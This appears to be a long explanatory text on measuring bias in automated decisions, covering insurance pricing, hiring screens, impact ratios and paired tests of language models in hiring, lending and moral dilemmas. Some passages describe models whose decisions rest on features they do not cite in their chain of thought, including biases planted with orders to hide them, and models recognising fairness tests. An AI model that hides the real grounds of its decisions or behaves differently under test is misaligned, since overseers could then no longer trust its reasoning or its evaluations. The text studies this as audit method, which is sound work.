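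Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had suggested the same thing. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The model's code included a check for whether it flagged some groups too often. The city never ran that check but says it ran similar ones.

In the loan example, the same method shows that the lender approves 100 of the 200 applicants when all are moved to district 1, but only 60 when all are moved to district 0. The 40 applicants whose result changes have payment records of 5 or 6, and their district alone determines whether they are approved. The rule doesn't use the applicants' group as an input, so someone who tested only protected attributes would report no problem. The gap between groups appears only in the outcomes, where the lender approves 46 people from group 0 and 34 from group 1.

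### Car insurance by ZIP code

American car insurers' use of location is undisputed, so the argument is about how much a driver's address should count. Drivers in mostly minority neighborhoods have long paid more than drivers elsewhere with similar safety records, and insurers have long replied that accidents are more likely in those neighborhoods. After a consumer group reported large differences in 2015, an industry association answered that rates are "color-blind and solely based on risk", as quoted in ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*.

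The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and Consumer Reports (2017) tested the industry's claim by comparing quotes for liability insurance with the average amount insurers had paid out in each ZIP code (the American postcode). Liability insurance pays for the harm a driver does to other people and their property. The comparison covered California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states where regulators had such data. If prices followed risk, ZIP codes with similar payouts should have had similar prices.

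Some car insurers, including branches of Allstate, Geico and Liberty Mutual, charged on average 30% more in minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with comparable losses. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more, the Associated Press (2017) reported. ProPublica compares two Illinois drivers, Nash and Hedges. Insurers paid out 20% less in Nash's mostly minority ZIP code than in Hedges's mostly white one, but Nash paid 51% more for the same part of his cover. Relative to local losses, his price was almost 1.9 times as high.

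James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called the study "inaccurate, unfair and irresponsible" in the title of a column that attacked its method and conclusions. The journalists defended their work in a reply that Carrier Management (2017), a trade magazine, printed in full.

One weakness of the method is that it compares average payouts for everyone in a ZIP code with the price quoted to one driver. Suppose one area has careful drivers on dangerous streets and another has careless drivers on quiet streets. Average payouts could be the same in both, but a careful driver would run a greater risk in the first area, and an insurer could reasonably charge more there. For this to explain the results, minority areas would need safer drivers and more dangerous roads than white areas with the same losses, and the pattern would have to hold across most of the companies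 in Illinois. That is possible, but the insurers would have to show it with their own figures.

The prices also don't show how each company set them. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* notes that many insurers charge one price throughout Chicago but a lower one in suburbs with similar risk. Such a company charges the same in the city's Black and white neighborhoods, so the disparity comes from the boundary it draws between the city and the suburbs. A reader of its rate tables would need a map and census figures to see this.

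Comparing prices with losses is more informative than comparing prices alone, because differences in losses are supposed to justify differences in prices. In the loan example, 40% of the people in each district would repay, but the lender approves 50% of applicants from district 1 and 30% from district 0. An investigator who knew only these percentages, and not the formula, would have good evidence that the address counts for more than it should.

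### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors of hiring systems usually have no equivalent of the insurers' payouts, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. They compare selection rates instead. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = *s*(group) / *s*(most-selected group).

In the loan example, group 0 gets 46 approvals (40 in district 1 and 6 in district 0), and group 1 gets 34 (10 in district 1 and 24 in district 0). The impact ratio for group 1 is 34/46, or 0.74.

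American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is why people call the test the *four-fifths rule*. Under the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the difference must also be statistically significant before it counts as *adverse impact*. The rule concerns jobs, but the arithmetic is the same for loans. To test significance, an auditor divides the gap between the two rates by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

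*z* = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁)].

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₀ and *n*₁ are their sizes, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A finding of adverse impact requires a result of at least 1.96. For the 200 loan applicants the result is 0.12/√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), or about 1.73, so there would be no finding. If the lender applied the same decision rule to 400 applicants and the rates stayed the same, the result would be about 2.45 and the lender would fail the test.

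The ratio does not identify the feature that caused the gap. Suppose a second lender ignores district and approves everyone with a payment record of 6 or more, and that 46% of its applicants from group 0 and 34% of those from group 1 have such a record. Its impact ratio is also 0.74, but it relies only on the feature that determines repayment. Someone might still object to its decisions, for instance if past discrimination had damaged the payment records of group 1, but that would be a different objection, and the remedy for the first lender's rule, removing the district bonus, would not address it.

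A lender can rely on an irrelevant feature and still have a perfect impact ratio. If half of each group lived in each district, the original lender would approve 40% of both groups, and the impact ratio would be 1. The lender would still refuse people in district 0 who would have repaid and approve people in district 1 who would default.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use impact ratios on a working system. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The study could not control exactly what differed between two applicants, as experiments that send made-up résumés to a language model can, but its applicants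 were real people and the results affected whether they got a job. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 people who already do the job play the games from how random people in its database play them. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treat a failure to be recommended as a rejection.

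Researchers from pymetrics had earlier analyzed all the recommendations together and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and got the same result. The company's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was 0.90, well above the threshold for scrutiny.

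But nobody applies to all 156 employers at once, and the American guidelines are about individual jobs. When the researchers calculated the ratios separately for each position, many fell below 0.8. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and corrected for running so many tests that some would come out significant by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
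|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some of these positions attracted very large numbers of people.

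Pooling results across a lender's branches can hide disparities within each branch. Suppose one branch adds two points for living in district 1, as before, and another adds two points for living in district 0. Each branch has 100 applicants from each group. The first approves 46 from group 0 and 34 from group 1, and the second does the reverse. Each branch has an impact ratio of 0.74, but together they approve 80 people from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1. This balance doesn't help an applicant who lives near only one branch.

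The number of affected positions may well be higher, because about 62% of the people in the data did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, and positions with too few answers dropped out of the analysis. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, overstates what the ratios show when it says that the system "discriminated" at these positions. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the investigation might find that the games measure something the job needs.

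The games may not predict how well people work. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether they do, and they cite critics who doubt it. The games contain no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. The gap may come from using current employees as the standard. If an employer's staff share ways of playing that have nothing to do with the job, a model trained on them will favor applicants who play the same way. To find out, someone would have to examine the pymetrics models as the journalists examined the one in Rotterdam, then check whether the important inputs predict job performance.

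### Rejection by every employer

The same records provide the first large test of Creel and Hellman's worry that shared software could shut people out everywhere. Creel also co-wrote the study that reports this test. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected every time even if each employer decided independently. At the average rejection rate of about 42%, roughly 3% of people would be rejected four times in a row, and about one in 6,000 would be rejected ten times in a row. The researchers repeated this calculation with the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance would predict, at every number of applications. They then applied the same test to an earlier experiment in which other researchers had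 sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

The comparison supports the idea that the shared vendor matters, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The earlier experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, and its invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary more, and if some are weaker candidates for almost every job, fair employers deciding independently would also tend to reject the same people.

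Some repetition is almost inevitable with pymetrics because it stores each person's results for 330 days and reuses them for every application in that time. Doing badly on one day can therefore hurt someone's applications to several employers. At least 42 of its models served more than one company, and anyone who applied to two positions that used the same model got the same score for both.

To see whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants for every job model it could still run. Across the 939 people and 495 models with results, every person got at least 52 recommendations. When the researchers simulated people applying only to jobs similar to those they had actually applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions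 had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan object that the number of people shut out depends on the number of places. This applies only partly here, because Pymetrics recommends everyone above a fixed score. A more varied set of screening tools would not create more jobs, but it would give more people a chance to have a human look at their application.

### What the law requires auditors to measure

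New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish between one ratio for all positions together and a separate ratio for each. A vendor could therefore pass such an audit with figures like those of pymetrics, which looked harmless until the researchers separated the positions. They recommend that regulators require a ratio for each position. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it applies to them.

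Even an audit of every position would measure only selection rates. It would not require anyone to find out which inputs a tool relies on or whether they are relevant to the job. A company could screen applicants by an arbitrary feature that is equally common in every group and still report equal selection rates.

The four-fifths rule is part of the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. A 2025 executive order by President Trump put that doctrine under scrutiny, and when Bommasani and colleagues wrote their paper, the order's effect on employment law was unclear.

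The European Union's AI Act is broader and classes systems used in employment as high-risk by default, which imposes duties on both their suppliers and the employers that use them. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The impact ratio and the racial categories in the pymetrics data come from American law, but Bommasani and colleagues think European companies could use similar methods to assess the risks of their own systems.

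## Paired tests in hiring, lending and admissions

An impact ratio can show that one group does worse than another, but not which feature is responsible. A *paired-input test* tests whether a particular feature changes the decision. The tester gives a decision-maker two versions of a case that differ only in that feature and compares the decisions, as the journalists in Rotterdam did when they scored the same welfare recipients once as men and once as women.

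### From employers to language models

The best-known early experiment of this kind tested human employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and reported the results in 2004. Some résumés had names that Americans associate with white people, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names that they associate with Black people, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). A later experiment with the same design found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, and Bommasani and colleagues used its 83,000 invented applications for comparison.

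An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Researchers who test employers therefore send résumés that also differ in other ways, and compare averages over many applications. A language model has no access to earlier requests unless someone supplies them, so a tester can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job advertisements. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

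A paired test that changes only the applicant's name measures the effect of that name. Names also suggest social class and how recently a family arrived in the country, so the test cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of race.

### Counting the pairs that flip

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of résumés to a model. In 910 pairs, both candidates get the same answer. In 60 pairs only the candidate with the white-sounding name gets an interview, and in 30 only the candidate with the Black-sounding name does. The 90 pairs with different answers are *discordant pairs*. The effect of the name is

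(60 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points.

*McNemar's test*, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, works out how easily chance could produce such a lopsided split. If neither kind of name had an advantage, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 45 of the 90 would go each way. With *b* and *c* for the number of flips in each direction, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10.

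Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of at least 10 less than 0.2% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the tester had put the two kinds of name on two separate sets of 1,000 résumés, and about half of each set had led to interviews. Ordinary differences between the résumés could easily produce a gap of 3 points, so the result would not be significant.

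The statistic measures only the net effect. If 45 pairs had flipped each way, it would be zero even though 90 decisions had changed with the name. Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The model invited only the white-sounding candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-sounding candidate in 1,421. The difference was not statistically significant, but almost 12% of all pairs got different answers. Either the model relied on names in ways that cancelled out, or some of its answers would have changed even with the same name. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness setting to zero, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) warns that this does not make a model's answers perfectly repeatable. A tester could check how often answers change on their own by submitting some résumés twice without changing anything.

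In the loan example, changing the group label produces no discordant pairs, while changing the district produces 40 among the 200 applicants, or 20%. All 40 favor district 1, so McNemar's statistic is 40²/40 = 40. To detect this, a tester has to think of changing the district and choose the right cases. Testing only applicants with payment records of 8 or 9 would produce no discordant pairs.

### An automated search for features

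*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate the features to test. Its program looks for features that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

The program first sorts a collection of cases, such as loan applications, into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases and proposes features that might sway a biased person. For each feature, it writes one instruction for adding the feature to a case and another for removing it. o3 is not given the tested model's decisions, so it cannot pick features that happen to match chance patterns in them.

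A second model then uses the instructions to write two versions of each case, and a third checks whether the versions differ in anything else. An accidental difference can distort the result. In the loan example, if whoever moved applicants to district 1 also raised their payment records by a point, the effect of district would appear to be 30 points instead of 20. The check removed 42% of the features that remained after the program discarded duplicates, leaving 90 for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for university admissions.

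The tested model then decides both versions of each case, and the program applies McNemar's test. Testing 100 features that made no difference would still produce about five "significant" results at the usual 5% level, so the program divides 5% by the number of features (the *Bonferroni correction*). With 100 features, the statistic has to reach about 12.1, so the invented result of 10 would no longer be significant. The program starts with about 200 cases and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a feature early if the evidence is already overwhelming or if the feature has almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the cost.

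Finally, another model reads the chains of thought from the discordant pairs. The program drops a feature if more than 30% of these chains of thought cite it as a reason for the decision. Dismissing a feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating a detail from the application does not. An earlier check drops features that the tested model routinely cites in the unedited cases.

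### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged 1,336 résumés for one software-engineering job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The table shows every kind of feature that passed all the checks. Each effect is a difference in acceptance rates, and the ranges cover different models and ways of signaling the same feature.

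| Task | Applicants the models favored | Models (of 7) | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names or other signs of being Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | People who wrote fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who wrote in a formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
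| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Karvonen and Marks had already found the preferences for women and Black candidates by hand, using the same résumés. The results for Spanish, fluent English and formal tone were new.

In one loan case, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to cover legal expenses. When the application contained grammatical errors, the smaller Gemma model rejected it and gave the low credit score as the reason. When the English was flawless, the model noted the same score but approved the loan, citing the applicant's low debt and stable job. The difference in any single pair could be due to chance, since Arcuschin and colleagues let the models' answers vary randomly. But chance should flip about as many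 decisions in each direction, and over 2,191 cases, clearly more flips favored fluent English.

The evidence on tone is harder to interpret. In one example, the larger Gemma model refused an applicant who wanted to "take a nice vacation" but approved the same applicant when the request was more formal. However, in the excerpts that Arcuschin and colleagues print, only the formal version says that the vacation is for the applicant's family, which might have made the loan seem more sensible regardless of tone.

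Speaking Spanish could be useful in some jobs, although the advertisement did not ask for it. To test whether the models favored language skills in general, Arcuschin and colleagues also added French, German or Mandarin to the résumés. Spanish had the largest effect in three of the four models tested, while French and German had little. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity. However, the test used only 200 pairs per language and did not include QwQ-32B, the model that had originally favored Spanish speakers.

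The table leaves out some of the strongest effects because models openly cited the features. In Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring task, fluent English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the chain of thought cited it 79% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry for admissions, largely because it mentions demographics so often that the program dropped 69 of the 79 features before testing them. In loan decisions, Grok often described such details as irrelevant, and the program counted that as citing them too. A model's absence from a row therefore does not show that it ignored the feature.

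### How far to trust the search

To check that the program could find real biases, Arcuschin and colleagues planted some in the larger Gemma model by instructing it to approve or refuse loans according to one of 20 features. In 40 of the 80 tests, the model was told to hide this from its chain of thought, and in the other 40 to state it openly. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed six hidden biases because the model that read the chains of thought misclassified them as citing the feature.

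The planted biases were much easier to find than natural ones are likely to be. Gemma's hidden instructions were to always approve one kind of applicant and always refuse the other, whereas the natural effects were at most 6 points. With 1,600 cases and a typical correction for many tests, the program would have an 80% chance of finding an effect of about 4.6 points, so it probably missed many smaller ones. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated one loan experiment five times, they found a gender effect every time, effects of English and tone four times, and an effect of ethnicity only twice.

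A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems odd for results that passed such a strict test. This is probably because the formula for the intervals is normally used for two separate groups, so it loses the precision gained from pairing.

The program can also find only features that o3 thinks of, and models may have preferences that nobody has thought to test for. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an experiment in which 15 models assigned members of four made-up ethnic groups to jobs and learned after each choice whether it had worked out. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but the models came to prefer certain groups for certain jobs, more strongly than people had in the same game. A tester who changed only race, sex and religion would miss such a preference.

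When the program finds a feature that affects decisions, someone still has to judge whether it should. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect on decisions "bias" and leave that judgment to the user.

### Which groups do models favor?

Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found favored women, and every racial effect favored minorities. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, an earlier study, found nearly the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three *embedding models*, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. In 85.1% of tests, white-sounding names were significantly more common among the selected résumés, and in 8.6%, Black-sounding names were. Men had the advantage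 in 51.9% of tests and women in 11.1%. White men had the advantage over Black men in all 27 tests that compared them.

Much of the racial gap may come from how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white-sounding names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black-sounding ones, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When they used equally common names, Black-sounding names were favored in 51.9% of tests and white-sounding names in only 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would face, but the second better separates the effect of race from that of familiarity. Both results are concerning because how common a name is has no bearing on the job either.

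The type of model probably matters as well. Gao and colleagues tested 14 chat models. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, invited candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Seven of the 13 later models favored Black-sounding names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most later models favored women.

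Gao and colleagues suspect that developers caused the reversal through *post-training*, when they teach a model how to behave. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected. This could explain why embedding models behave differently, since their developers train them to match texts, not to treat people fairly. But neither team compared the same model before and after post-training, and one model is weak evidence about all models released in 2023.

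Chat models also differ in which groups they favor. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) covers research in which open source models steered equally qualified women toward lower-paid jobs. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o ranked women ahead of men, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. However, these rankings compared résumés from different people, so some of the difference may have come from the résumés themselves.

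The task can change the result even when the model stays the same. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. When the choice brought a benefit, such as a mortgage, a promotion or a university place, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When it brought a loss, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose her 48.7% of the time. If the models had simply rated women's files more highly, they should have spared women from losses about as often as they gave them benefits. Vohra and Ravikiran mention a 2024 study in which models favored some groups when choosing whom to hire but offered them lower salaries. According to research reviewed in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the wording of the job advertisement may also affect which gender a model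 favors.

A test that compares only two names would miss the effect of including a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had names with the same résumés without them. Some models gave a résumé a lower score when it had a name, whatever race the name suggested, while others gave it a higher one.

### One candidate at a time or side by side

Many of the conflicting studies also differ in whether the model sees one candidate or several. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped. All 22 models favored women, who were chosen in 56.9% of the comparisons. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher.

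When two candidates are almost equal, even a small preference may decide between them. In the loan example, the effect of district likewise nearly doubles when two applicants compete for one loan. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so side-by-side choices were especially sensitive to names. The effect of names would probably be smaller among candidates who differed more clearly in quality.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested directly whether this reversal occurs with applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest in any of these studies. The models rated applicants, accepted or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four.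 The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognize an obvious test. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They were just as likely to say this when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so they may have recognized the test from the identical text. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable racial preference.

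These results are good evidence that names have no large racial effect on the five models' decisions under these conditions, but they do not rule out small effects. For hiring, an extra experiment ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. The limits for loans and medical care were looser, and each field had only 12 basic applications. Gao and colleagues found that one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, favored Black-sounding names by about one point. If only that model did so, the average across the five would shift by 0.2 points, which Vohra and Ravikiran could easily have missed.

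The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and recent chat models mostly show small effects or none. An employer who wants to know whether names affect its screening would learn more from testing its own model and instructions than from these averages.

### Hiding names and swapping places

In Rozado's CV experiment, the gender gap disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to men and women. But the models chose Candidate A slightly more often, so the label, which is also irrelevant, affected their decisions.

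Real résumés contain more clues than Rozado's, because he had asked for CVs with no signs of gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women more often use words such as "volunteered" and men words such as "repaired". Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and other personal details from real résumés and still found that language models gave high scores to candidates from some racial groups more often than others. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product. This was not a paired test, so the gaps could partly reflect differences in qualifications.

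The largest effect in Rozado's CV experiment came from the order of the candidates. Models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models showed this preference. In his study of 24 situations, models chose the first-listed option 57.2% of the time when the choice brought a benefit, but the effect was weak or absent for losses. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that first-listed candidates had an advantage, of about a tenth of a place in a list of four. This advantage was at least as large as any racial effect they measured, though they could not show that it was reliably larger.

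Order does not explain Rozado's result for gender. Because he swapped the names within each pair, a model that always chose the first candidate would have chosen women exactly half the time. But order can affect the result for an employer who makes each comparison only once. If order had no influence, first-listed candidates would win about half the time, so a rate of 63.5% means that order decided at least 27% of the choices. The employer could find these cases by running every comparison in both orders, but would then need another way to decide them.

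## Tests with irrelevant mood, wording and surroundings

In Rozado's CV experiment, models often chose whichever candidate appeared first, although the order had nothing to do with either person. Other researchers have tested whether mood, phrasing and the room behind a speaker have similar effects, by changing only these and keeping the person or the dilemma the same.

### Unrelated stories before a moral question

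Some psychology experiments suggest that people help others more when they smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby, though critics doubt the evidence. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar weakness. They collected 30 texts and 30 images that carry a mood but have no bearing on the question that follows, which they call *moral distractors*. Each set is split evenly into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. One pleasant text describes a slow breakfast with a newspaper, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man grabbing the reader's sleeve outside a train station.

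The items came from psychological collections in which people had already rated how pleasant each one was. To keep the items irrelevant, the researchers removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson, and in the main test they put the word "Later" between the story and the dilemma. They admit that they cannot guarantee the items are irrelevant for every purpose.

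The main test used MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short dilemmas with two possible actions each. In 687 of them one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and Shaw and colleagues used these probabilities to measure small shifts. Where one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, they computed

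*p*(follows) / [*p*(follows) + *p*(breaks)],

averaged over both orders of the options. The table shows the results for the clear dilemmas.

| | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

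Shaw and colleagues emphasize Llama's fall, which they put at over 30% averaged across moral rules. The table shows a fall of 29.7 points, but neutral stories alone produced a fall of about 20 points. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from having any story at all, and only about nine points from its mood. Qwen's results are better evidence that mood matters, because neutral stories hardly changed its figure and unpleasant ones lowered it by almost 13 points. For GPT-4.1, the difference between neutral and unpleasant stories was 0.9 points.

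If a program always takes the likelier answer, its decision on one dilemma stays the same when that answer's probability falls from 98% to 86%. The averages don't show how many answers flipped, so they are weaker evidence of reliance than a count of discordant pairs would be.

The researchers also asked the models to judge other people. In 500 questions about whether an action was wrong, Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 16.9% after a neutral story and 33.1% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1 moved slightly the other way. Shaw and colleagues conclude that unpleasant stories generally make models more disapproving, but their results for 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly fit this conclusion less well. Qwen's probability of blaming only the writer was 48.5% with no story, 22.1% after a neutral one and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. This shift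 is toward leniency and is larger than Llama's.

Images had much less effect than texts, at most about 1.6 points in the two small models tested. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

An adviser who keeps recommending inaction may prefer doing nothing, or may just tend to say "no". To tell which, a tester has to ask the question both ways. Answering "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" means advising silence, while answering "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" means advising the person to report. An adviser who says "no" to both has therefore given opposite advice about the same case.

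In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The models usually favored inaction, and more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, most models also leaned toward answering "no", while people did not. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. Both tendencies appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

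Only the preference for "no" is clearly a mistake, because the grammar of the question is morally irrelevant. The difference between acting and not acting may be morally relevant, since many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without this training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The hiring studies suggested that post-training had changed which groups models favor, but they had no such before-and-after comparison. Although the Llama comparison covers a single model family and different biases, it shows that chatbot training can introduce a dependence on irrelevant features.

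Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman cannot pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with statements such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery. The table gives the average endorsement over all 14 dilemmas.

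| Statement | Four small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77%, so they mostly disagreed with whatever the statement was. This looks much like the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The jump from 24% to 77% therefore does not mean that the models came to favor robbery. The last two statements also mention a goal, such as saving the daughter, so they test more than the word "not".

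The yes-or-no format also exaggerates the problem. Two trained annotators read a sample of 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action. The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, which may have encouraged such contradictions. Based on the annotators' labels, support across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the final statement. The answers still varied with the wording, but much less than in the table.

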